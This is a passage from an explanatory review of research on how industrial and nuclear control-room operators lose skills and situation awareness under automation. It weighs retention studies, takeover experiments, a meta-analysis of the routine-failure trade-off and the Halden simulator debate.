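When Frank and Kluge combined the three studies, the practice group made significantly fewer mistakes than the test group, and the test group did no better than the mental rehearsal group. The testing effect suggests that the test group should have done best. Educational psychologists have often found this effect, in which people remember material better if they have to recall it in a test than if they study it again.

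This is a weak test of the theory, because the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once. Practising also required students to perform the task, whereas the classic experiments compare testing with rereading or similar study. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same number of attempts and let only one use the manual. Frank and Kluge also report a suggestion from colleagues that the testing effect is more likely with fixed material, such as facts, than with a process that keeps changing.

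Despite the results, the researchers conclude that a skill test might be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, though they warn that it could lead to more mistakes. A company could reasonably choose it only if mistakes in the procedure would do little harm. In earlier experiments, published in 2014, the same researchers found that carrying out the procedure as a test preserved the skill better than answering questions about it, so a written exam is a poor substitute for performing the task.

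### Stress, and recovery within a few attempts

Managers anxious to resume production often watch real start-ups. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) tested whether this pressure makes skill loss worse. They trained 76 students on the 13-step start-up, gave about half of them a practice refresher a week later, and tested everyone two weeks after training.

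Just before the final test, half of the students in each group gave a mock job interview and counted backwards in steps of 17. They did this on camera in front of two unfriendly assessors in white coats. Their saliva showed a marked rise in the stress hormone cortisol. The other students did similar exercises without an audience. Everyone then started the plant five times without help.

| Group | Litres of gas, end of training | Litres, first attempt two weeks later | Litres, average of last two attempts | Tank readings entered on first attempt (of 3) |
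|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refresher, no stress | 360 | 257 | 333 | 3.0 |
| Refresher, stress | 342 | 276 | 335 | 2.4 |
| No refresher, no stress | 360 | 127 | 305 | 2.1 |
| No refresher, stress | 357 | 150 | 277 | 1.6 |

Stress did not reduce output, but it made students miss more of the tank readings. They seem to have protected the main task at the expense of watching the rest of the plant. Refresher training improved both, but stress increased missed readings by about as much in the refreshed students as in the others. An operator could therefore remember a procedure well under pressure and still lose track of the plant's condition. However, the stressful interview came before the start-up, and the effect might have been different if the assessors had stood behind the students as they worked.

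Without a refresher, output on the first attempt was less than half of what it had been at the end of training. The averages and spreads that Kluge and colleagues report imply a loss of about 2.4 standard deviations in two weeks, whereas the meta-analysis would predict roughly 0.3. A fast decline is not surprising, because the students had only just learned the procedure and had to recall every step. Still, the result makes the 0.08-a-month average an unsound basis for deciding how often operators should rehearse a start-up.

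Most of the lost output came back quickly. By the third attempt, after at most nine minutes of running the plant, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The students had no manual during these attempts, so they either remembered the missing steps or worked them out from how the simulation responded. This fits the idea that they had lost access to the skill better than the idea that they had lost the skill itself. However, each group had about 20 students, so the study could have missed a moderate remaining difference. The stressed group without a refresher was still producing about 58 litres less than the stressed group with one.

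The students who had a refresher did far better on their first start-ups than those who had not, but the two groups scored much the same on a later written test of the procedure. Everyone had taken five turns at the controls before the test, which may have reminded them of the answers. Even so, an examiner could not have told from the written scores which students could start the plant at the first attempt.

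### Two weeks under advanced process control

Students in the Bochum experiments spent the gap away from the plant, whereas operators usually spend it watching automation run the plant, which might preserve some of their skill. A study at Lamar University in Texas is closer to the operators' situation, but no published report of it seems to exist. The only available account is an interview with Dave Strobhar in Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023). Strobhar founded the Center for Operator Performance, which commissioned the study.

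According to Strobhar, James Henry of Lamar trained engineering students for about three weeks to run a debutaniser, a distillation column that separates butane and lighter gases from heavier liquids. The students then spent different lengths of time with advanced process control (APC) switched on. After one week they had lost about 10 percent of their skill. After two weeks their accuracy had fallen from about 60 percent to about 30 percent, and it stayed there for students who spent up to six weeks under APC.

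Accuracy fell by about six percentage points in the first week (10 percent of the initial 60), 24 in the second and none after that. This timing is odd because it matches neither the usual slowing of forgetting over time nor the steady decline fitted in the later meta-analysis. Small groups could produce this pattern by chance, but Strobhar did not say how many students took part or what "accuracy" measured.

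The study also may not have measured skill alone. If students took over a running column without a briefing on its condition, part of the drop could be an out-of-the-loop problem, meaning that they didn't know the column's current state.

The sponsors' interests don't clearly favour one result over another. According to Wright State University's *how to build a better operator* (2012), oil companies drive the centre's work, and its members include the control system suppliers ABB, Emerson and Yokogawa. The suppliers have reason to prefer findings that favour automation. Strobhar is a principal of Beville Engineering, the consultancy that manages the centre. Beville specialises in operator performance and might benefit from a finding that operators need help.

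Strobhar expected working operators to perform better than the students but to show a similar pattern, as he said they had in other comparisons. The interview includes no operator data to support this. Acting on what he called a "gut feel", some plants were already switching APC off for a week at a time so that operators could practise. For now, the study is a reason to test operators within weeks of switching on APC, but its percentages are too poorly documented to set a training schedule.

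### Short refreshers in the chemical industry

Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB) interviewed skilled workers and managers, ran an online survey, and found signs that people were losing skills on the job. Surveys like this can show which skills people worry about losing, but people may not notice that they have lost a skill until they need it.

Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, tested two short refreshers in the chemical industry, which has no established standard for them, unlike aviation and shipping. In the first trial, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergency tasks in virtual reality. They made fewer errors, responded faster and handled the emergency scenarios better. In the second, 45 people took part in three game-like sessions at work to improve how teams communicate and share tasks. Afterwards they used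 these teamwork skills more and were more aware of them.

Both trials show that a company can fit refreshers into ordinary working life, which the Bochum laboratory could not establish. However, the first trial involved trainees, who were still learning the job. The second relied on assessments before and after the sessions, and people may also improve because they know what the assessors are looking for. Neither trial shows how long an experienced operator could safely go without a refresher.

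Klostermann and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of complex mental skills and refreshers in high-risk industries and found that even minor refreshers can help. In *How to keep knowledge alive for emergencies*, Ruhr-Universität Bochum's summary of the findings, Klostermann gives watching a video as an example and adds that less experienced staff benefit more from hands-on practice than from purely mental repetition. This was a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without combining the results to estimate the size of an effect. It supports giving operators some kind of refresher but doesn't show how much skill a video would preserve.

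### From students to working operators

Professional operators have far more training than students who spent two hours on a simulation, so their skills should fade more slowly. Tatel cites an earlier meta-analysis in which practising beyond the point of proficiency improved retention by about 0.6 standard deviations. Occasional use also seems to help. In studies where people had a few chances to perform the task during the gap, their accuracy declined more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month.

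But long service does not guarantee much practice at a particular task. Frank and Kluge note that time spent on a task matters more than years in the job, and that experience does not fully prevent skill loss. Studies of airline pilots are also relevant to the latter point. An operator with 20 years at a plant may have performed a particular start-up four times. For that procedure, she could be closer to the students than her seniority suggests, particularly if she joined after the plant was automated.

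However, the Bochum results may understate how much skill operators lose, because the students were away for two weeks and an operator may go years without using a skill. If the levelling-off at Lamar is real, the students may already have shown most of the loss, but if skill keeps declining steadily, as the later meta-analysis suggests, an operator could lose much more. None of the process control experiments lasted long enough to show which pattern holds over several years, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate either one that far.

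In the Bochum tests, the students also no longer had the manual, which a control room would normally provide. Many of their mistakes were wrong valve settings or steps, some of which a written procedure would prevent. An operator with the procedure may still be slow to find the right controls or coordinate two sequences. The experiments are probably more informative about work that leaves no time to read, because they exaggerate how much slower work depends on memory.

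The biggest gap concerns faults that nobody has seen before. Klostermann and colleagues distinguish between using a known skill after a long break and adapting it to a new situation. The Bochum experiments tested the first. Even in the branching task, students had learned both branches and how to tell which to follow. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to work out what is wrong before she can choose a procedure, and how well students remember 13 steps is weak evidence of how long that diagnostic ability lasts.

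## Laboratory experiments on taking back control when automation fails

Takeover experiments are much shorter than retention experiments. Participants learn a simulated task, do it for a while with automation that works well, and then have to cope when the automation fails without warning. Researchers measure how quickly participants notice the failure, how long they take to choose a response and how well they carry it out. For comparison, other participants do the task by hand throughout, or with less automation.

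Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, used a task like a simple video game. Thirty students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached the centre. They could not clear them all, so they had to choose between them. The computer's share of the work varied across ten levels, from none to all. In two of the ten-minute trials, the computer handed the whole task back three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times and used questions to test whether students had seen what was happening, understood it and could predict what would come next. This method directly tests situation awareness and can identify someone who is performing well but has stopped following the process.

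### What an hour or two can test

The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who has run many experiments of this kind, lists three things that can go wrong when automation unexpectedly fails: people don't notice, don't understand what is wrong, or have lost the manual skill they need (*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, 2021). A session of an hour or two can test the first two but reveals little about lost skill, because participants usually learned the task that day and have gone only minutes without doing it by hand. In their retention analysis, Arthur and colleagues found almost no loss in people tested within a day.

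In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested whether a short period of automation by itself harms performance. They gave 24 young adults three tasks at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four gauges, and managing fuel. For 18 of them, software took over one of the tasks for ten minutes and then handed it back, four times. Their performance after the handovers was not reliably worse than before. Each task was automated for only six people, so the experiment could have missed a small decline.

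Practice can distort the comparison between groups. People who work by hand for the whole session keep improving at a task they have only just learned, while people with automation don't get that practice. If the automation group does worse after a failure, part of the gap may come from skill they never acquired. In that respect they resemble Bainbridge's later generations of operators, who never ran the plant by hand. This matters less in experiments that first train everyone to a good standard.

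### Slower decisions after an expert system fails

*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the best-known experiment on the out-of-the-loop problem. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules drawn from human specialists. Endsley and Kiris varied how much control participants kept over the decisions. Then the expert system failed and participants had to decide for themselves.

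After the automation failed, people took longer to decide in the conditions where their situation awareness was low. How much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations for the loss, including poor vigilance, complacency and changes in the feedback people received. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, meaning that people who watch a system make decisions take in less of the situation than people who make the decisions themselves.

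If they are right, an operator could look at every display on schedule and still be out of the loop. Suppose software recommends a change in load every few minutes and she approves each one after checking it. She has seen the same readings as a colleague who works out the changes by hand, but she has not had to compare them or predict what a change will do. Letting her make some of the decisions might fix this, whereas telling her to pay more attention would not.

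Automation could have reduced awareness and slowed decisions through separate mechanisms, so the experiment does not prove that low awareness caused the delay. It also did not test whether people understood the software. Endsley listed poor understanding as a separate problem in slides from 2000.

### Why steady automation gets less checking

An operator has to notice that the automation has failed before she can take over. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, showed that people can stop noticing failures within about twenty minutes. They ran two experiments with 40 people in all. The 1992 report describes in detail one with 24 people, using the same joystick, gauge and fuel tasks.

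Participants did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while software monitored the gauges. In each ten-minute block, a gauge drifted out of range sixteen times. The software usually detected the fault and corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

Participants did twelve blocks over four sessions. For half of them, the software was equally reliable in each of the first ten blocks, always catching 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and 9 for others. For the other half, it switched between these two rates from one block to the next. In the last two blocks, the software caught no faults for anyone.

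The two groups did about equally well in the first block. From the second block on, people with steady software found significantly fewer of the faults it missed. After the fourth block, those with changeable software caught more than 80 percent, while the steady group's detection rate stayed low. When the software stopped working altogether, the steady group improved but still found fewer faults than the other group.

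Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. Both groups detected faults well when they monitored the gauges manually, so the steady group did not lack the skill. The groups also did equally well at the joystick and fuel tasks, so the changeable group did not catch more faults by neglecting its other work. In the 1993 article, people who had only the gauges to watch caught the failures very efficiently, whether the software was steady or not. The lapse appeared when other tasks competed for attention, as they do on most shifts.

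People were as complacent with software that missed 7 of 16 faults as with software that missed only 2. They apparently formed an opinion of the software early and stopped revising it. But only about six people were tested at each miss rate, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

Two features of the experiment limit what a plant manager can conclude from it. The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, which may have encouraged them to neglect the gauges, though both groups had the same instructions. The software also failed at least twice every ten minutes, whereas a reactor runback might fail once in a career. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance with software that was 99 percent reliable or better, but did not test this. They may well be right, since an operator with such software gets almost no reminders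 that it can fail.

### Eighteen experiments combined

Researchers compared people with and without automation as early as the 1970s. From about 1990 they began to compare different amounts of automation, with conflicting results. In some experiments more automation led to worse takeovers, in others there was no difference, and Endsley and Kiris found that a middle level worked best. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments to look for an overall pattern.

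The researchers were testing the routine-failure trade-off, the hypothesis that more automation improves performance while it works and worsens performance when it fails. They also called it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The basic worry goes back at least to Bainbridge, but they predicted more specifically that each increase in the degree of automation would further improve performance during normal operation and further worsen it when the automation failed.

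Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and then by how well people performed, treating conditions as tied on performance if the difference was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the orders match exactly, −1 if they are reversed and near 0 if they are unrelated. If an experiment had three degrees of automation and people did significantly better with each increase, tau would be 1. If they did significantly better only with the highest degree, tau would be about 0.82.

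| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | As predicted | No link | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Worse performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Lower situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Lower workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The averages are all in the direction the hypothesis predicts. The first three were statistically significant by the researchers' test, but the workload result was not. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is among the stronger cases, with a tau of −0.837 for both awareness and performance after the failure.

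The video-game experiment, published in full as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), is an exception. In the meta-analysis, more automation in this experiment is associated with better awareness (0.597) and has almost no relation to performance after a return to manual control (0.025). One possible reason is that the computer handed the task back so often that students would have learned to expect it, and an operator who expects to be in charge again within minutes has good reason to keep following the process.

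Tau also measures only how consistently performance changes with automation, not how much it changes. An average of −0.337 could come from experiments in which people took two seconds longer to respond or from experiments in which they crashed, so nobody can use it in the kind of expected-cost calculation that Sheridan and Parasuraman proposed.

### When automation starts choosing the response

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for the point at which more automation does the most harm, which they thought might lie between the stages of analysis and choice of action. Six of the 18 experiments compared automation on either side of this boundary. In those six, tau was 0.68 for routine performance, somewhat higher than the overall average, and −0.90 for performance after a return to manual control.

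Their explanation resembles Endsley and Kiris's. People remember things better when they have produced them themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who chooses the response has to build a mental picture of the plant to do so, and she still has that picture when the automation fails.

The −0.90 figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a return to manual control, and members of the meta-analysis team ran both. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey published the first in 2011, as *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, and the second in 2012.

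An experiment with a simulated robotic arm provides some further support. The meta-analysis used its results for routine performance, workload and awareness, but not those from after the automation failed. Wickens describes those results. Participants moved the arm past obstacles to a target, a task that takes astronauts a lot of training because they have to combine three camera views. Some steered entirely by hand, some steered with a line on the screen showing the correct path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line.

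The automation worked perfectly through training and six trials. On the seventh, the software had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. People with the autopilot had been the fastest and most accurate until then, but they did worst on this trial. The line alone had also improved routine performance, and it did little harm when it was wrong. Both groups saw the same bad information, so the difference seems to come from whether they were still steering.

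AI tools for control rooms can leave the choice of response to the operator or make it for her. Suppose a feedwater pump trips and sets off forty alarms. A tool that ranks alarms might put the pump's lost power supply at the top of the list, leaving the operator to decide whether to reduce reactor power or shut the reactor down. If the tool is out of service the next time this happens, she will have to find the important alarm herself, but she will have practice in choosing the response. A tool that resolves faults would decide to reduce power and start doing it. An operator who has watched it do this for a year has made none of those choices, and she might have two minutes to make one when the tool fails. The laboratory effect appears within hours, so any skill she had lost over the year would add to it.

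Software that recommends an action, such as a runback, and waits for the operator's approval is still selecting the action. Onnasch and colleagues advise that, where a return to manual control is a serious concern, people should keep some part in both choosing actions and carrying them out.

The alarm-ranking tool may still be unsafe, because the figures for return to manual control come from cases where the automation stopped helping completely. A ranking tool could also put the vital alarm thirtieth on the list while appearing to work normally, and an operator who had come to trust the top of the list might never reach it.

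Some pairs of tools can't be ranked by how automated they are. For example, software that hides every alarm but one does all of an early stage of the work, while software that suggests three possible responses does a little of a later stage. Onnasch and colleagues had no way to decide which is more automated, and none of the 18 experiments compared such a pair.

### Restoring awareness with a display

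If poor takeovers come from low awareness, better information should improve them even without extra practice. Wickens describes tests of this idea with 48 people with air traffic control experience. Software advised them how to keep planes apart, for example by telling one aircraft to climb. The advice was right for several blocks of traffic, but then it directed an aircraft into the path of another.

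Half of the participants had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes as well as the usual view from above. The others had only the view from above, and they resolved far fewer conflicts the first time the advice was wrong than when it was right. This drop was much smaller among participants with the side view, who also gave better answers to questions about the traffic and did slightly better when the advice was correct.

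Neither group had extra practice at resolving conflicts by hand, so lost skill is unlikely to explain the gap between them. But the side view might help any controller avoid a vertical conflict, even one who had never used the software, because the view from above does not show altitude clearly. Testing a group that worked entirely by hand with the side view would show how much of the benefit came from bringing people back into the loop.

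### How far the results can be trusted

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is solid, but the evidence about failures is thinner. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance. Their p-values were 0.031 for performance after a return to manual control and 0.049 for awareness. The more usual two-tailed tests would give about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the conventional limit of 0.05. One-tailed tests are defensible when researchers predict a direction in advance, but two of the eleven experiments found better awareness with more automation, so an effect in the opposite direction was possible. The workload result is weaker than it seems in the paper, which reports a p-value of 0.056, because the test statistic implies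 about 0.11 even with a one-tailed test.

The average comes from only nine experiments on return to manual control, so a few can dominate it. Removing the two experiments run by the meta-analysis team would weaken the average from −0.337 to about −0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance. The meta-analysis also gave every experiment equal weight, regardless of size. It treated every non-significant difference as a tie, which may have hidden real effects in small experiments, so the true relationship could be stronger than the average.

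The results also give only limited support to the idea that low awareness explains poor takeovers. The meta-analysis counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of low awareness, so it did not always measure awareness separately from performance. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, which had the strongest possible trade-off (1 for routine performance and −1 after the failure), awareness did not change reliably with automation. Wickens acknowledges that the overall link between automation and awareness was weak, and that a correlation doesn't show what caused the poor takeovers.

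Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. One experiment used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts, in drone control, air traffic control and flying. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to settle that. In a 2005 air traffic control study by Metzger and Parasuraman, the degree of automation made no reliable difference to any of the six outcomes the meta-analysis covered. None of the expert groups ran an industrial plant, where Jamieson and Skraaning doubt the model's predictions.

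## Experiments with professional operators in realistic simulators

Most participants in the laboratory takeover experiments had only just learned their task. Reactor operators train for years, work in crews and follow written procedures, and any of these might help them take over when automation fails. Researchers can test this in a full-scope simulator of a control room. The most relevant experiments come from the Halden Project, a Norway-based international research programme on nuclear control rooms.

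For a typical experiment, researchers and experts on plant operation write a scenario, such as a leak during a routine test, and decide in advance what a good crew should do. The crew then works through the scenario while the simulator logs every action and cameras record the room. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes a 2009 experiment in which an expert also watched each crew and pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to fall out of the loop.

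Samples are nearly always small because plants need their licensed operators on shift and a crew of three gives only one measurement of crew performance. Some measures also take a lot of work. Halden researchers once estimated operators' awareness from where they looked, but this proved impractical because somebody had to score the eye movements by hand. Idaho National Laboratory's *HUNTER3 User Guide* (2024) describes using a simplified simulator, partly because human performance data are easier to collect on it than on full-scope training simulators.

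When only a few crews are available, researchers can detect smaller differences by testing each crew under every condition and comparing it with itself. Even then, with eight crews and two conditions, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. If the average difference is half a standard deviation, the chance is about 23 percent. A crew that has already dealt with one failure is also likely to be watching for the next.

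### A stuck valve at four degrees of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the routine-failure trade-off with licensed crews. They used data from a 2002 Halden experiment that was not designed to test that hypothesis. Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system. Each crew worked once without procedure automation and once at each of three increasing degrees of it, in random order.

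Every scenario began with a routine test of the system that relieves excess pressure in the reactor. Over about half an hour, 16 small pilot valves had to open and close, and the crew checked that each pilot valve's relief valve closed again. One pilot valve failed, leaving its relief valve stuck open. The software could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. Operators could solve the problem by closing a block valve, but the experimenters did not tell them this.

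A second fault followed, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the trip of a condenser cooling pump. This activated the relief system, so the crew had to close the block valve quickly to keep the reactor from losing coolant and cooling too fast. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which exposed the stuck valve again. The stuck valve and the second fault differed across the four versions of the scenario.

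| Outcome | Prediction as automation increases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower after a failure | No reliable difference |
| Task performance | Worse after a failure | No reliable difference |
| Workload | Lower | No reliable difference |
| Situation awareness | Lower | Higher |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | None | More problems |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | None | Worse |

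Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should not depend on the hypothesis in complex workplaces. They relied most on the awareness scores, which moved in the opposite direction to the prediction. They report that automation explained 30 percent of the variation in awareness scores and 20 percent of the variation in out-of-the-loop ratings, but these figures come from different tests. The 30 percent is for a straight-line trend across the four conditions. The test used for the ratings, which looks for any difference between conditions, gives only about 11 percent for awareness, with a p-value of about 0.05, so the out-of-the-loop ratings were the clearer result.

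Like the laboratory experiments, this one was too short to detect skill decay. At most, it could show whether automation put skilled people out of the loop.

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA [degree of automation] Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the automation had kept working when the valve failed. They would have expected a failure of the procedure software, such as disappearing, suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical condition. Software that keeps working might even help a crew deal with a broken valve, in which case more automation would do no harm.

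In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They had a reasonable case that the scenario involved a takeover, since the software could not continue and the crew had to work out what to do. Automatic controllers and procedure software often reach their limits because something else in the plant has broken. Even a later critic who accepted most of the other objections agreed that this kind of automation failure was realistic.

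In their 2018 table of results from complex workplaces, Jamieson and Skraaning listed this experiment's performance result as routine performance. In their 2020 article, they instead treated it as performance after a failure and said the experiment had no routine measure.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about it. A narrow definition covers only faults in the automation, while a broad one might include anything the automation does unexpectedly. Skraaning (2024) presents a classification of these failures in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, and the reactor runback can illustrate it.

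| Type of problem | What it covers | Example with a runback |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A fault in the automation or its power supply | The runback software loses power |
| Systemic failure | Automation that goes wrong because of its inputs, other systems or conditions it was not designed for | A faulty sensor shows that the tripped pump is still running |
| Interaction breakdown | Automation that hides or misrepresents what it is doing | The software enters a mode that the display does not show |
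| Human or organisational slip | Wrong settings, poor training or mistaken beliefs | Someone leaves the runback switched off after maintenance |

Bainbridge's leaking tank is a systemic failure in this scheme, because the level controller hides the leak while working as designed. A laboratory experiment in which software stops working can't show how long an operator would take to discover such a leak.

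Fifteen commentaries followed. Cooke's *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* argued for placing failures within a larger system of several people and machines. *Framing Automation and Human Error*, by Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), proposed a complementary classification. Another commentary reviewed studies of automated driving and found only two that used systemic failures, which suggests that researchers have indeed tested a narrow range. Commentators concerned with nuclear regulation shared the worry that simple laboratory experiments generally don't predict performance in complex process control.

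A more serious criticism was that nobody had shown that people respond differently to these types of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this and said their current experiments were meant to test whether they do. Until there are results, researchers can use the classification to choose scenarios, but not to explain why operators took over poorly in one experiment or well in another.

Wickens and colleagues' objection therefore still holds, but more narrowly. The 2002 experiment provides evidence about software that stops because of a fault in the plant, but it provides little evidence about software that disappears or gives wrong advice, as when a diagnostic tool crashes or misreads a sensor.

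### The awareness measure

After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant measurements from 1 to 6. The researchers scored each rating only as agreeing or disagreeing with experts' judgement. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operator might also give the right answer from general knowledge of the plant.

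Jamieson and Skraaning replied that no measure of awareness has been validated well enough for process control. They had not wanted to freeze the simulation to ask questions, because this interrupts the work. Their questionnaire grew out of the earlier eye-movement method. Scores from that method correlated with those from an established question-based measure, with a magnitude of about 0.5. This supports the eye-movement method, but the questionnaire would need its own comparison.

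Asking the questions at the end of a scenario is also a problem, because by then a crew may have worked out which readings mattered, even if it was confused for the first twenty minutes. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve caused trouble throughout, so operators did not have to recall a single past event. But the repeated trouble also gave a confused crew several chances to catch up before the questions were asked.

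This objection is valid. The questionnaire may measure something useful, but the experiment does not show that automation improved, or even preserved, operators' knowledge of the plant's current state. The sceptics can fairly reply that the 2014 meta-analysis also relied on some indirect measures of awareness.

### Too few crews, and too many valves

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to show that automation had no effect. In response, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. With the larger set, they calculated a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect, but found no reliable difference in response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70).

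That answers much of the objection, at least for large effects. But any such calculation assumes a particular effect size, and more scenarios can't fully replace more crews. A modest delay could matter in a two-minute takeover and still be hard to detect when crews vary widely.

A later critic added that crews encountered a stuck valve in all four scenarios, so the last one could hardly have surprised them. Jamieson and Skraaning said that the solution was far from obvious. Some crews found the block valve early, others late or never, and some did not use it promptly when the next scenario began differently. The task was evidently hard enough to reveal a difference. But crews can expect a stuck valve even if they are unsure how to fix it, so the experiment remains a poor test of how people respond to an unexpected failure.

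The operators' own ratings are harder to interpret. Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight, since the questions directly concerned being out of the loop and the answers tracked the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested that operators might have disliked unfamiliar software or picked up on what the experimenters expected. Both readings are plausible, but experienced operators might also have noticed that they were struggling and worked harder to protect the plant. Their performance would then hold up until a more demanding event. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but a plant whose crews made similar complaints would have good reason to investigate.

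### Earlier evidence from the same programme

The 2002 experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. A related experiment on a simulator belonging to the French power company EDF did. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures in normal operation, and the degree of automation had no reliable effect on their performance after a failure, their awareness or their workload.

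This experiment shows that automation can bring a routine benefit without an obvious cost, but it could easily have missed a real cost. The statistics that Jamieson and Skraaning report imply only about six participants, most of them engineers rather than licensed operators. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure software.

The 2009 experiment used much more automation. Software took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent reactor power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched performance scores, recordings and interviews for signs that crews had fallen out of the loop. They identified 17 probable cases, but Jamieson and Skraaning concluded after expert review that the expected decline was absent. The experiment varied displays, staffing and scenario difficulty, but had no group doing the same work by hand. It is therefore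 stronger evidence that skilled crews can cope with extensive automation than that automation doesn't affect them.

For a 1998 experiment, experts classified six realistic scenarios as having high or low automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from simulator records, they could get almost any ranking, depending on whether they measured the number of automatic actions, their duration or the manual work they replaced. A plant has hundreds of automatic devices, and there may be no single scale for comparing the degree of automation in two versions of it. This is less of a problem when researchers change one piece of software, as they did in 2002.

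### When procedure software gives wrong information

*Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) summarises a 2018 experiment by Taylor and colleagues that came closer to what Wickens and colleagues had asked for, because the procedure software itself failed. Operators used the computerised procedures of the AP1000, a modern pressurised water reactor. The software automatically checks whether each step's conditions hold and tracks the operator's place in the procedure. In different trials, the step checking failed, the place-keeping failed, or the whole system went down and operators had to continue on paper.

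Operators always checked the steps for themselves, whatever the software indicated, but they still sometimes missed its mistakes. Fernandes and colleagues note that these mistakes may be especially hard to spot when the software wrongly shows what the operator expects. After losing the place-keeping function or the whole system, some operators struggled to remember which step they had reached.

Losing one's place is an out-of-the-loop problem. These operators may still have known how to carry out every step, but the software had been tracking their place in the procedure for them. A paper procedure with each completed step ticked off would help more than extra practice at the steps. However, the account gives no results for operators who used paper throughout, so the experiment can't show how much of the trouble came from automation.

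Interviews and tests with 19 people from five Nordic control rooms point to a further problem, with the software that starts up and shuts down their plants' turbines in a sequence of 50 to 70 small steps. Operators described unexpected behaviour when switching from manual to automatic operation, and said it was hard to know what to do if the sequence stopped partway. An operator in that position may know how to run the turbine by hand but not which steps the software has finished, what is holding up the next one or what will happen if she restarts the sequence.

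### Air traffic controllers and railway signallers

Metzger and Parasuraman's 2005 study tested experienced air traffic controllers with software that warned of conflicts, meaning aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Controllers performed better with the software when it was reliable (p = 0.01). When the software failed to deal correctly with a conflict in an experiment with 20 controllers, they tended to do better by hand than with the software (p = 0.14).

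Both results lean towards the trade-off, although the second is too uncertain to establish it. Controllers always did the trial with the faulty aid last, when they had the most practice, so the order probably did not cause the disadvantage. Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless count this experiment among those with professionals that found no effect, because the 2014 meta-analysis had scored it as zero on every outcome. Two other experiments on their list were even smaller, one with six participants and the other with three at each level of automation. In both, the non-significant results leaned towards worse performance with more automation, but such small experiments are weak evidence for or against the trade-off.

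Railway signalling is closer to control-room work, since signallers supervise a network from screens and set routes for trains. In *Impact of automation* (2015), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three arrangements in which signallers routed every train themselves, used a system that sent trains along preset paths, or supervised software that set routes from the timetable. The signallers worked through normal and disrupted service.

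Signallers reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruption, and performance differed least between signallers at the highest level of automation. These results are encouraging for automation that keeps working through a crisis. But as in the 2002 Halden experiment, the problem was in the system being controlled, and the route-setting software was still available. A signaller who lost that software during a disruption would have to route all the trains by hand while finding out where they were.

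### Showing operators what the automation is doing

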